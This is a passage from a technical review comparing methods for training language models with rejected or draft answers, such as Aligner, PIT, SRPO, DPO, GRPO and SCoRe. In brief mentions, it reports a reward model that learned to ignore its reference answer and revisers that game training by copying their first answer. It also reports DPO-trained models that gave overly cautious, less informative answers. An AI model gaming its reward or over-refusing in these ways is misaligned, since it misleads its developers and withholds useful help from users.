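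Length explains at most part of these gains. Corrections of Claude 2's answers were more than three times as long as the drafts, but corrections of Llama2-70B-Chat's answers were about a quarter shorter, and they still won by 95 points on the emotional conversations. On AlpacaEval, a public leaderboard that adjusts for length, the smallest Aligner raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate from 55.0% to 58.3%. The gains were much less impressive on tasks that require a correct answer. On the MATH problems, the 7-billion-parameter Aligner improved Llama2-7B-Chat by 12.8% and GPT-4 by 0.1%. A small reviser can evidently make a stronger model's answers safer or kinder even if it can't correct that model's mathematics.

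A strong model may not need a trained reviser either. Prompting GPT-4 to criticise and revise its own answers raised helpfulness by 26.6 points, compared with 17.5 for Aligner. But Aligner raised harmlessness more, by 26.9 points compared with 15.3.

Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B with SFT, RLHF and DPO, and compared each resulting model's answers with Aligner's corrections of the original Alpaca-7B's answers. They repeated the RLHF and DPO comparisons on three public sets of preference pairs. The table gives Aligner's win rate minus its loss rate, in percentage points.

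| Training data | Aligner against | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts and corrections | SFT | +23.1 | +0.4 |
| Drafts and corrections | RLHF | +24.4 | +21.9 |
| Drafts and corrections | DPO | +49.1 | +0.1 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF pairs | RLHF | +8.7 | +8.8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF pairs | DPO | +33.3 | +27.0 |
| HH pairs | RLHF | +9.6 | +3.4 |
| HH pairs | DPO | +5.6 | +30.9 |
| UltraFeedback pairs | RLHF | +25.5 | +13.1 |
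| UltraFeedback pairs | DPO | +27.2 | +6.1 |

Aligner did at least as well as the other models in every row, including those with ordinary preference pairs. But the other models answered once, while Aligner's system wrote a draft and then a correction.

The SFT row comes closest to removing the draft, because SFT trains a model to answer from the prompt alone. It suggests that the draft improved helpfulness and made no difference to harmlessness. However, the training settings differed greatly. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was twenty times higher for Aligner than for the SFT model. Aligner's larger versions also start from Llama 2, a newer model than the one behind Alpaca-7B. Ji and colleagues did not test Aligner with an unrelated or empty draft.

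Models without a reviser were also tested with extra computation. Eight upstream models wrote five or ten answers to each question, and the answer selected as best was compared with a single draft corrected by Aligner. Aligner won on average on all seven measures, but on every measure its average margin was larger against the best of ten than against the best of five. Having more answers to choose from shouldn't make the best one worse, so the selection method must have picked badly by the judges' standards. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how Aligner compares with good selection.

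Comparing systems by total size is more informative. Llama2-7B-Chat with the 7-billion-parameter Aligner did better than Llama2-13B-Chat, which is nearly as large as the pair. A 13-billion-parameter model with an Aligner of the same size did slightly worse than Llama2-70B-Chat. So adding a reviser can be a reasonable use of a fixed amount of computation, although Aligner also had the advantage of corrections from GPT-4 and human annotators.

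There is some direct evidence that Aligner uses the draft. Ji and colleagues found a direction in its internal activations that controls how much it rewrites. Adding or subtracting this direction moved the output between near-copies of the draft and heavy rewrites. Without this intervention, Aligner copied more from good drafts than from bad ones. Aligner therefore doesn't ignore the draft entirely, but these results don't show whether the faults in a draft help it write a better answer or only trigger it to stop copying and start again.

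Corrections can also improve first answers if the upstream model trains on them. SFT on Aligner's corrections raised Alpaca-7B's helpfulness by 14.0 points and its harmlessness by 63.7. DPO on the same texts, with the draft as the rejected answer, raised harmlessness by 57.1 points but lowered helpfulness by 51.3. With a 13-billion-parameter model, SFT raised helpfulness by 28.4 points and DPO lowered it by 9.6. Ji and colleagues attribute the losses to overly cautious answers that contain less information. In this experiment, training on the corrected text alone worked better than training on the pairs, at least with DPO.

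### Correcting one sentence at a time

A full draft is hard to repair if the mistake comes early. In a mathematical solution, one wrong step can make everything after it wrong, and a reviser that finds the mistake has to redo the rest by itself. This could explain why Aligner improved GPT-4's mathematics so little.

Lou, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Stream Aligner*, have the reviser step in after every sentence. The upstream model writes the next sentence of an answer, and the reviser either copies or rewrites it. The upstream model then continues from the corrected text. The loss is Aligner's loss for a single sentence, with the question and the answer so far in the prompt:

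minimise −log p(corrected sentence | question, answer so far, draft sentence)

Alpaca, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models wrote the draft sentences for training. GPT-4, Llama3-70B-Instruct and Qwen1.5-110B-Chat corrected them, with instructions to rewrite bad sentences, improve neutral ones and keep good ones.

In mathematics, the method did better than training the upstream model directly. On the easier levels of the MATH problems, Stream Aligner raised the accuracy of Llama3-8B-Instruct by 5.8 points. With data made from the same questions, SFT lowered it by 0.5 points and DPO raised it by 0.3. A reviser with 2 billion parameters did as well as an Aligner with 70 billion. A 70-billion-parameter reviser raised the accuracy of Llama3-70B-Instruct by about 3.6 points after 15 rounds, nearly the same as an 8-billion-parameter reviser did. If the revisers were solving the problems themselves, the larger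 one should have done much better. Lou and colleagues conclude that small corrections draw out knowledge that the upstream model already has.

The results for helpfulness and harmlessness are less steady. The main reported gains for a 2-billion-parameter reviser working on Llama2-70B-Chat, 41.2 points in helpfulness and 36.0 in harmlessness, come from the seventh round of corrections. The corrected answers were 32.7 points less harmless than the originals after the second round and 12.0 points less harmless after the sixth. The gain in helpfulness peaked at 76.1 points after the third round and fell to 9.9 by the tenth. Lou and colleagues blame an unstable evaluation for the fluctuations and wordy answers for the fall in helpfulness. Ten rounds improved helpfulness less than one pass of Aligner, which raised it by 21.3 points in the same comparison.

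Test-time computation was again unequal in the comparison with SFT and DPO, because those models wrote each solution once and without help. The reviser received only real drafts, so it is unclear how much its replacement sentences depended on the sentences they replaced.

### Rewarding the improvement

Aligner needs corrections, which cost more than labels. PIT, the method of Wang and colleagues, uses only the pairs that developers already collect for training reward models. The tests used PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023. Training has three stages, each with a third of the pairs:

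1. SFT trains the reviser to write the selected text with the prompt and the rejected text as input.
2. A reward model learns to read two answers to the same prompt and score how much better the new answer is than the reference.
3. In reinforcement learning, the reviser writes new answers with a reference answer in its prompt, and the score from the second stage is its reward. A penalty keeps it close to the model from the first stage.

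Wang and colleagues also tried an unlikelihood penalty in the first stage, but they left it out because it made the results worse, as it had with GPT-J.

The second stage first went wrong in an instructive way. Initially, the reward model only had to score a selected text against a rejected reference above a rejected text against a selected reference. It found a shortcut, which was to ignore the reference and score the new answer by itself. Wang and colleagues then added cases in which the new answer and the reference are the same text, and required

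gap(selected, rejected) > gap(selected, selected) > gap(rejected, selected)

with gap(rejected, rejected) also in the middle. The first inequality compares the same new answer against two different references, so a model that ignores the reference cannot satisfy it. A reviser trained by SFT can take the same kind of shortcut, and neither Aligner nor the first stage of PIT has a comparable safeguard.

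Even a perfect gap reward does little to train the reviser to use the draft. If rewards follow the Bradley–Terry model, the gap is r(new answer) − r(reference). The reviser cannot change the reference, so the second term is fixed, and maximising the gap is the same as maximising r(new answer), as ordinary RLHF does. The draft can then influence the result only through the habits the reviser learned in the first stage. The trained reward model differed from a perfect one because it gave exact copies negative scores, where a true difference would be zero, and so discouraged repetition. Wang and colleagues chose to score the gap directly because ordinary reward models rank very good answers unreliably, and direct scoring is less noisy.

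Reinforcement learning had two rounds. The first used the dataset's selected and rejected texts as references. The second used answers from a PaLM 2 model that had already gone through RLHF. These answers were much harder to improve, since GPT-4 preferred them to the dataset's selected texts in 72% of dialogues and preferred the selected texts in only 17%.

The main baseline was Self-Refine, which prompts the model to criticise its answer and then rewrite it. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won and lost; the rest were ties. GPT-4 and a small reward model that was not used in training judged the answers.

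| Comparison | GPT-4: wins | GPT-4: losses | Reward model: wins | Reward model: losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue: PIT against draft | 55.5 | 27.3 | 46.3 | 32.3 |
| Dialogue: Self-Refine against draft | 60.9 | 17.2 | 40.3 | 31.4 |
| Dialogue: PIT against Self-Refine | 38.3 | 42.2 | 41.3 | 37.6 |
| Summaries: PIT against draft | 44.5 | 24.2 | 41.9 | 34.7 |
| Detailed instructions: PIT against draft | 48.4 | 14.8 | – | – |
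| Detailed instructions: PIT against Self-Refine | 45.3 | 35.2 | – | – |

PIT improved on its drafts in every test. In dialogue, the two judges disagreed about which reviser was better, so Wang and colleagues asked people, who preferred PIT 47.1% of the time and Self-Refine 23.5%. (These percentages equal 8 and 4 out of 17, so there may have been few comparisons.) Wang and colleagues attribute GPT-4's preference for Self-Refine to a bias toward long, detailed answers.

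The two revisers used about the same amount of computation, though Wang and colleagues estimated that PIT used slightly less because its prompt is shorter. PIT used more computation than the drafts it was compared with, since it needed both a draft and a revision. Wang and colleagues did not test sampling two answers from the original model and keeping the better one, which would have taken about as much computation as a draft and a revision.

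PIT also went through reinforcement learning twice, while the model that wrote the drafts went through it only once. Wang and colleagues tested revisers with only one round, to show that both are necessary. As scored by the small reward model, the reviser with only the first round won 40.5% of comparisons with the drafts and lost 36.1%. With only the second round, it won 28.9% and lost 28.7%. So with equal amounts of reinforcement learning, having a draft in the prompt brought almost no advantage. Wang and colleagues did not compare PIT with a model that answers from the prompt alone after two rounds.

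Wang and colleagues also had PIT revise its own revisions, five times in all, and rated the results with Elo, the system used to rank chess players. In dialogue, the drafts scored 921 and the five revisions scored 1033, 1016, 1018, 1036 and 1025. The first revision's gain of 112 points corresponds to beating the draft about two thirds of the time. For summaries, the drafts scored 900 and the revisions scored 1022, 1049, 1031, 985 and 1013. Revisions after the first did not reliably improve the scores, and their order changed when Wang and colleagues shuffled the comparisons. They suspect that the tasks were too easy to need more than one revision. As with Aligner, there was no test with an unrelated draft.

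### Training first answers and revisions together

Choi and colleagues take up the danger that a reviser ignores its draft. They warn that SFT can teach a model to predict the correct answer from the prompt alone, and they make a similar objection to SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning to train a model to correct itself and rewards the quality of the final answer. Their own method, SRPO, rewards a revision for beating the draft in front of it. It also trains the model that writes the draft, through a contest between the two:

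min over the drafter, max over the reviser: E[ P(revision beats draft) − β KL(reviser) + β KL(drafter) ]

E is the average over drafts and revisions, and KL measures how far a model has moved from its reference model. The reviser is trained to make its revisions win as often as possible, while the drafter is trained to write answers that even the best reviser can hardly improve.

For the reviser, the best solution has the same form as the one behind DPO, with the chance of winning in place of the reward:

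p*(revision | prompt, draft) = p_ref(revision | prompt, draft) × exp(P(revision beats draft) / β) / Z(prompt, draft)

Here the draft matters even in theory. Suppose two possible revisions have rewards of 3 and 5 in the Bradley–Terry model. Against a draft with reward 0, they win 95.3% and 99.3% of the time, and with β at 0.1 the formula favours the better revision by a factor of only 1.5. Against a draft with reward 4, they win 27% and 73% of the time, and the factor is about 100. The reviser therefore learns a much stronger preference for the better revision when the draft is good than when it is poor.

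DPO can cancel Z because both answers in a pair share a prompt, but this Z also depends on the draft. Choi and colleagues therefore compare the revision with an exact copy of the draft, which by convention beats the draft half the time:

P(revision beats draft) = 1/2 + β [ log ratio(revision | prompt, draft) − log ratio(draft | prompt, draft) ]

Each ratio is the trained model's probability divided by the reference model's. For a labelled pair, the left side is 1 if the revision is the selected text and 0 if it is the rejected one. The loss is the squared difference between the two sides, so training needs no reward model or new samples.

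Each pair enters this loss twice. With the weight-loss summary as the draft, the loss makes the calorie summary more likely relative to a copy of the weight-loss summary. With the calorie summary as the draft, it makes a copy of the calorie summary more likely relative to the weight-loss summary. The model learns to replace a bad draft and to keep a good one. SRPO thus uses rejected text in both of the ways this field has tried, as part of the input and as an output whose relative probability the loss lowers. Unlike DPO's loss, this one has a fixed target for the margin. With β at 0.01, the value in the summarisation tests, the target is 50 in log-probability, and training pushes the margin back down if it grows larger.

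The best drafter follows from the same Z, which is large when the reference model offers many revisions that would beat the draft:

p*(draft | prompt) ∝ p_ref(draft | prompt) / Z(prompt, draft)

A second squared loss trains the drafter and the reviser jointly. The same language model does both jobs, revising if its prompt contains a draft and drafting otherwise. In tests with different weights for the two losses, training with the reviser's loss alone came close to the best results, so the contest, the most elaborate part of the theory, contributed little in practice.

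In theory, SRPO's solution doesn't depend on how common each answer is in the dataset. Choi and colleagues illustrate this with three answers, A, B and C. C beats A 70% of the time and B 75% of the time, but A beats B 99% of the time. If all three are equally common, DPO trains the model to prefer C. If 70% of the dataset's answers are B, A wins more of its comparisons than C does, and DPO trains the model to prefer A. SRPO trains it to prefer C in both cases.

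### SRPO against DPO, with and without revision

The summarisation tests used LLaMA-7B, trained on 93,000 of the pairs of Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues. The training drafts came from these pairs, but at test time the model revised its own answers up to five times. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones. SRPO's fourth revision did best on Reddit posts, though only modestly better than DPO. On XSum, which contains news articles rather than Reddit posts, SRPO won 90% of the comparisons after five revisions, 15 percentage points more than DPO.

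DPO and IPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model, had the same number of passes as SRPO, so the computation was nominally equal, but neither gained anything from revising. However, neither had trained with a draft in the prompt, and the prompt called the draft an "example summary" without asking for a better one. In the examples that Choi and colleagues print, the DPO model returns its draft word for word. A fairer comparison would have used the same computation to sample several summaries from the DPO model and pick the best.

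The printed examples also show what SRPO's revisions do. For an article about a Welsh dispute over tributes on graves, the model's draft says that a minister has rejected a petition for a new law. The first revision keeps the draft's wording and adds the minister's reason, and the next four revisions are identical to it. The reviser clearly used this draft, and it improved it by making it longer. Since the human-written XSum summaries are very short, some of the 90% may reflect GPT-4's preference for detail. (The DPO and IPO summaries printed for this article describe an unrelated court case, which may be a slip in the table.)

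A later test used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, 64,000 pairs of chatbot answers, and the 500 difficult prompts of Arena-Hard. SRPO did best after one revision, when it won 56% of comparisons with Meta's instruction-tuned version of the model. With further revisions, the win rates of all the models fell sharply. SRPO's first answers beat DPO's first answers in 53.7% of comparisons and IPO's in 51.1%. With only 500 prompts, the small lead over IPO could easily be chance, so this test is only weak evidence for the first-answer claim.

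After one revision on each side, SRPO had a win rate of 67.5% against DPO and 57.5% against IPO. This is better evidence that SRPO learned to revise, but part of the gap may come from DPO's answers getting worse when revised, which the DPO model was not trained to do. Neither comparison matched SRPO's revisions with DPO's first answers, which would have shown how much a user gains from the extra pass. Choi and colleagues designed their method to address the risk that a reviser ignores its draft, but they did not test for this by giving the model a draft from another prompt.

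## The view that rejected text should be made less likely

A model trained to revise needs a draft each time someone uses it. DPO and reinforcement learning need the rejected text only during training, and they train the model's first answers directly.

The first argument for a negative gradient is that filtering doesn't control what else becomes more likely besides the selected text. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) observed this with real preference data in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. When they fine-tuned models on selected texts only, the rejected texts also became more likely, and the gap between the two log-probabilities ended up close to zero. The models had learned what selected and rejected answers have in common, but very little about how they differ.

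If a preferred and a rejected answer begin with the same words, the upward and downward terms of the DPO gradient cancel exactly on those words, so the update comes from where the answers start to differ. The experiments with CUT also supported using a penalty, but the unlikelihood penalties that damaged GPT-J and made PIT worse suggest that its strength needs to be controlled. DPO limits the downward push by weighting the gradient, and GRPO limits it by clipping.

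### When filtering is too slow

In 2024, published findings conflicted on whether reinforcement learning was essential or whether DPO, or even filtering, was enough. Tajwar and colleagues separated two ingredients that most comparisons had mixed, the negative gradient and on-policy sampling. On-policy sampling means training on answers from the current version of the model instead of a fixed dataset. DPO on fixed data uses only the negative gradient, repeated filtering of fresh answers uses only on-policy sampling, and PPO uses both.

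Their simplest experiment used toy answers of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100, with a known reward for every token. The starting model rarely wrote the highest-reward tokens in one version and already favoured them in the other. For the same total number of samples, a model trained by filtering learned faster when it drew small batches often than when it drew large batches, because samples in a large batch became outdated as the model changed during training. The difference was much smaller when the starting model already favoured the highest-reward tokens.

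To isolate the negative gradient, the researchers trained on fixed data only. Filtering, which trained the model on only the best of several answers, earned lower rewards than IPO, a variant of DPO. Adding a term to the filtering loss that made the rejected answers less likely raised its rewards to match IPO's. Because only that term changed, this is the paper's cleanest evidence that the negative gradient helps. But filtering beat IPO when answers were one token long and the starting model already favoured the good ones.

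Language models trained with an artificial reward based on length behaved in the same way. When the reward gave shorter answers a higher score, the starting model seldom wrote the best answers, and DPO shortened the answers much more than filtering did. The two methods did about equally well when the reward favoured answers close to the dataset's average length.

Tajwar and colleagues also trained the open models Pythia-1.4B and Mistral-7B on ordinary preference pairs, with a separate reward model in place of human judges. DPO improved on the starting model by much more than filtering did. They point out that preference labels tend to favour long answers, so some of this gain may come from longer answers.

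Combining the two ingredients also worked well. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model ranked them, and the model then trained on the resulting pairs with the DPO loss. In the toy problem, the combined method (with IPO's loss) learned faster and ended with higher rewards than training on fixed pairs. In the length experiments, it also beat PPO and repeated filtering, except when the target was the average length. In that case, all the methods did about equally well.

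### Committing to one good answer

With unlimited data and training, all these methods would reach the same ideal model, the p* of the DPO derivation. Tajwar and colleagues explain their results by how the losses measure the distance that remains:

forward KL = Σ p* × log(p* / p)

reverse KL = Σ p × log(p / p*)

The sums run over all possible answers, and p is the model being trained. Filtering fixed data reduces the forward KL, which becomes large if the model gives very little probability to any good answer. Reinforcement learning reduces the reverse KL, which becomes large if the model writes answers that the ideal model would almost never write.

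Suppose the ideal model writes each of two good summaries 49.5% of the time and a bad one 1% of the time. Model A writes each of the three summaries a third of the time. Model B writes the first good summary 98% of the time and each of the others 1%. The forward KL is 0.36 for A and 1.59 for B, so it favours A, even though A writes the bad summary a third of the time. The reverse KL is 0.91 for A and 0.63 for B, so it favours B. Tajwar and colleagues call the reverse KL mode-seeking because it favours a model that concentrates on one peak, or mode, of the ideal distribution.

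DPO does not minimise the reverse KL, but they show that it has a similar effect, because the probability it takes from a rejected answer goes disproportionately to the answers that were already most likely. Their theorem about the margin proves less than the experiments suggest. It shows that for any model there is some dataset on which a negative gradient widens the margin at least as fast as SFT does, but not how common such datasets are. It also guarantees a benefit to the selected text's own probability only if raising that probability doesn't tend to raise the rejected text's. Two summaries that share most of their words probably fail this condition, which can lead to likelihood displacement.

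### Training on wrong answers alone

When a program can check answers, researchers can completely separate the push towards right answers from the push away from wrong ones. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) gave each right answer to a mathematics problem a reward of +1 and each wrong one −1. They trained one copy of a model only on its right answers and another only on its wrong answers. Throughout training, each copy wrote new answers to the 7,500 training problems in MATH, eight per problem. The right-only copy therefore learned from fresh samples filtered for correctness, while training never pushed the wrong-only copy towards anything it had written.

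The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test problems and on AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems. The figures are the percentage of problems answered correctly in one try, or at least once in 256 tries.

| Training | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME, 1 try | AIME, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
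| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, right answers at one tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On MATH, the wrong-only model gained 12.5 points on the first try, nearly as much as GRPO's 13.1. With 256 tries, it matched the untrained model, while the right-only model fell 5.7 points below it. The AIME results at 256 tries follow the same order, but the wrong-only model's lead over the untrained one is two problems.

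Zhu and colleagues explain this by the effect of penalising a single token. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities. If training penalises a token with probability p, that token's logit falls in proportion to p(1 − p), and the logit of any other token, with probability q, rises in proportion to pq.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, and it picks the most likely one and gets the problem wrong. A penalty with a step size of 1 changes the probabilities to about 41%, 37%, 17% and 5%, so the second token gains most. If the same choice had been right, a reward would have changed them to about 59%, 24%, 13% and 4%. Repeated rewards make the answers the model already gives more likely and reduce the chance of other answers that may also be right.

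This is compatible, up to a point, with the idea that negative gradients concentrate a model's probability on a few answers, although the two seem to conflict. When a token is penalised, the probability it loses goes mainly to the most likely remaining token. But a sampled token is usually a likely one, so penalising it flattens the top of the distribution.

Because of the factor p(1 − p), a penalty also has little effect on tokens the model is nearly certain of. This protects grammar and basic knowledge that appear in a wrong answer, but it equally protects confident mistakes. Penalties also stop once the model no longer makes the mistake. Even so, training on wrong answers alone made performance decline after several hundred steps, so Zhu and colleagues suggest keeping the right answers at a tenth of their usual weight.

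They do not claim that penalties teach new knowledge, and their results with Qwen3-4B suggest that penalties don't. This model can answer directly or reason at length first, in a "thinking" mode. After training that penalized wrong answers in the non-thinking mode, it solved 94.0% of MATH problems on the first try, compared with 93.9% after GRPO and 94.5% for the untrained model in thinking mode. The penalties apparently gave the model access to an ability it already had. Training on right answers alone did not.

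Penalizing rejected answers can help only if enough of the remaining probability lies on good answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already solved 63% of the MATH problems, so probability could often shift to a right answer. On a hard problem, wrong solutions vastly outnumber right ones, so penalizing one wrong solution may only make another more likely. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) reports the conjecture that learning from wrong solutions is of marginal use on such problems.

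Wrong solutions also contain correct steps. In *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025), researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on 19,000 solutions with wrong final answers, taken from an open dataset of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The model scored 31.67 points higher on AIME 2024 than Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version, and across benchmarks it came within 5 to 10% of a model trained on correct solutions. Much of the gain probably came from imitating a stronger model, but penalizing every token would have made the useful reasoning in these solutions less likely. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that models learn more from near misses than from random errors, so the choice of mistakes matters too.

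### The angle between gradients

Another argument for rejected answers is geometric. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) compares the full GRPO gradient first with the gradient from answers with a negative advantage, then with the gradient from those with a positive advantage.

Most of a language model's weights form matrices, and the gradient for each matrix has the same shape. A standard method, singular value decomposition, breaks such a gradient into directions ordered by strength. The researchers kept the 128 strongest input directions of each gradient. Together these span a subspace, much as two directions span a plane. If A and B are matrices whose columns are the two sets of directions, then

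cos θᵢ = the i-th singular value of AᵀB

defines 128 principal angles between the subspaces. An angle of 0° means that the subspaces share a direction, and 90° means that the best remaining match is perpendicular. The researchers took the mean of the 128 angles and averaged it over the model's layers.

The mean angle to the full gradient was 28.0° for the negative-advantage answers and 40.5° for the positive ones. Two random subspaces of this size would be roughly 80° apart in a space of a few thousand dimensions. Both kinds of answer therefore change the weights mostly along the same input directions as the full update, and the overlap is greater for the negative ones. Gradient size doesn't explain the greater overlap, since the negative gradient's length was 92% of the full gradient's and the positive gradient's was 122%. The researchers conclude that corrections of poor answers largely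 determine the update's direction.

That conclusion is stronger than the measure supports. Principal angles compare axes and ignore which way a gradient points along them. A gradient and its exact opposite therefore have a mean principal angle of 0°, even though a step along one would undo a step along the other. The measure also ignores the output side of each matrix and gives the weakest of the 128 directions the same weight as the strongest.

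An ordinary angle between whole gradients could even reverse the order. If the positive and negative parts add up to the full gradient, lengths of 122% and 92% put the positive part about 48° from the full gradient and the negative part about 79° from it. (With other ways of scaling the two parts, the angles would differ.)

A small angle doesn't show that the negative answers caused more of the improvement in accuracy either. To test that, researchers would have to train models without the negative answers. In the same study, the usual practice of reusing answers with clipping produced an update 47.4° from the purely on-policy one, but models trained this way still improved a great deal. The paper presents the angles as diagnostic evidence. All its experiments used Qwen2.5 models.

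### How close filtering comes

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found only a small difference between filtering and methods that penalize wrong answers. If penalties were so valuable, filtering should have done clearly worse. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-instruct on about 860,000 mathematics problems, sampling new answers at every iteration. RAFT, the simplest filtering method, fine-tunes on the right answers. RAFT++ adds PPO's clipping and a correction for answers written by an earlier version of the model. Reinforce uses the plain policy gradient, with +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

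| Method | Penalises wrong answers | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | no | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | no | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| DPO on fresh pairs | yes | 48.8 | – |
| Reinforce | yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ beat every method that penalised wrong answers except GRPO, which led it by 0.2 points on Qwen and 0.8 on Llama. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but then its answers became less varied and GRPO overtook it. This agrees with what Zhu and colleagues saw when they trained on right answers alone.

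Reinforce did worse than RAFT++ mainly because of problems where every sampled answer was wrong. Reinforce penalises all of those answers, whereas GRPO gives them an advantage of zero. In tests that changed one component at a time, Xiong and colleagues found that skipping such problems accounted for most of GRPO's lead over Reinforce. A version of Reinforce that dropped problems whose answers were all wrong or all right scored 56.4 on Qwen and 28.5 on Llama, level with GRPO.

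Zhu and colleagues, who trained only on wrong answers, also penalised answers to such problems, and their training worked well. Their problems may have been easier for the model. Before any training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 88% of the MATH test problems at least once in eight tries, so a group of eight wrong answers was probably uncommon. Xiong and colleagues sampled only four answers per problem, and their problem set includes olympiad questions.

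The experiment by Zhu and colleagues also tests filtering fairly, because the right-only model and the GRPO model both trained on the same problems with fresh samples. On the first try, the right-only model scored 2.2 points below GRPO on MATH and 1.3 points above it on AIME. Penalties therefore seem to add little to filtering with fresh samples for first answers to checkable problems. Their clearer benefit is that the model keeps more of the different ways it can answer correctly.

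Filtering did much worse in an experiment from *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026), which trained Qwen3-4B-Base with LoRA. Each problem gave a range of whole numbers and a series of operations, such as keeping the multiples of 7 and then tripling them, and asked for a single number. Filtering and GRPO used the same 100 problems, and each used 19,200 sampled answers. But filtering sampled all its answers from the model before this training, while GRPO sampled 64 from the current model at each of 300 steps.

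With training problems of mixed difficulty, accuracy on the test problems was 67.3% before training, 69.6% after filtering and 78.8% after GRPO. The gap between filtering and GRPO was 8.4 points with easy training problems and 10.9 points with 73 problems that the model solved only some of the time before training. Poor tuning of filtering is unlikely to explain the gap, since Chaudhry tried nine configurations of filtering for each set of problems and only one of GRPO.

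Stale data explains part of the gap. When filtering resampled from the improving model over three rounds, it recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points. The remaining 7.7 points cannot all be attributed to the negative gradient, because GRPO also refreshed its samples a hundred times as often, used a higher learning rate and, on these 73 problems, drew more answers. Filtering also had few right answers to hard problems, which made up a third of the mixed set but supplied only 595 of its 7,961 right answers. Most of GRPO's gain came on hard test problems.

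Chaudhry notes that the results don't contradict those of Xiong and colleagues, because their filtering sampled fresh answers at every iteration. All these experiments agree with the older result from *DeepSeekMath* that GRPO makes a model reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Given 64 tries, Chaudhry's untrained model solved 98.0% of a set of 100 test problems, and the GRPO models solved between 95.7% and 96.7%.

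## The view that a model should be rewarded for improving on its past attempts

GRPO lowers the probability of a wrong answer, but the model never receives that answer as input. Aligner and other supervised revisers take drafts as input, but they learn by imitating corrections already written. Several research groups have combined the two approaches by putting earlier attempts in the prompt and using reinforcement learning to reward what the model writes next.

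Their main argument is that imitating a fixed set of corrections teaches a model to fix the mistakes of whichever model wrote the drafts. Training changes the model, so it starts to make different mistakes, and imitation gives it no practice with those. If the model revises its own latest answers and a program scores the revisions, it practises on the mistakes it currently makes.

Past attempts may also contain information that a reward leaves out. When GRPO penalises a slow program, the score only changes the weights, so the model can't compare that program with a faster one while it writes a third. Independent sampling can be wasteful, because a model may make the same mistake in every answer to a hard problem. A model that has just read its failed answer could try something else, though it may instead repeat what it read.

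### Why imitating corrections did not work

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) first tested whether imitation was enough to teach a model to correct itself. They had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solve MATH problems and then revise its solutions. They told it only that there might be an error, so it had to judge whether to change anything.

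They built two fine-tuning datasets from the model's own answers. The first follows a method called STaR and includes only cases in which the model revised a wrong first answer into a right one. The second, Pair-SFT, pairs wrong answers with right answers to the same problems, so it is close to the basic in-context recipe, with the wrong answer as the rejected text. They also tried adding examples in which both answers were right, to teach the model when to leave an answer alone.

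The table gives percentages of problems. The last two columns show how often a revision repaired a wrong answer or spoiled a right one.

| Fine-tuning | First answer right | Revision right | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR, with right-to-right examples | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
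| Pair-SFT, with right-to-right examples | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |

Without fine-tuning, revision introduced more errors than it fixed. Pair-SFT prevented most of the new errors but barely increased the number of fixes. With right-to-right examples added, the Pair-SFT model's revisions never turned a wrong answer into a right one, or the reverse. Kumar and colleagues measured how much the text changed between answers and found that the fine-tuned models often made no edits. They call this pattern "behaviour collapse", in which the model learns to write the best first answer it can and then leaves it almost unchanged.

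They also found direct evidence that the source of the mistakes matters. During fine-tuning, they tested how well the model corrected a fixed set of first answers from the original model and new first answers of its own. It became better at correcting the fixed answers, even on validation problems, but substantially worse at correcting its own. A reviser trained on a public set of preference pairs could have the same weakness, since the drafts in such sets were usually written by other models.

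### A bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one

SCoRe, a method from Kumar and colleagues, trains a single model on first answers and revisions that the model writes during training. A checker scores both answers only during training, so at test time the model has to decide by itself whether its first answer needs correction.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on this task can also lead to behaviour collapse, because the model can earn a high reward by improving its first answer and copying it. SCoRe therefore has two stages:

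1. The model earns rewards for right revisions, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. It can't avoid the need for correction by writing better first answers, so it has to learn to revise.
2. Training improves both answers, and the revision earns a bonus for progress.

If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the revision's reward in the second stage is

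r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

In *ReAPO*, Dao, Morton-Ferguson and colleagues (2026) set α to 10 for the MATH experiments. A revision then earns 11 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right answer right, −10 for making a right answer wrong, and 0 if both answers are wrong.

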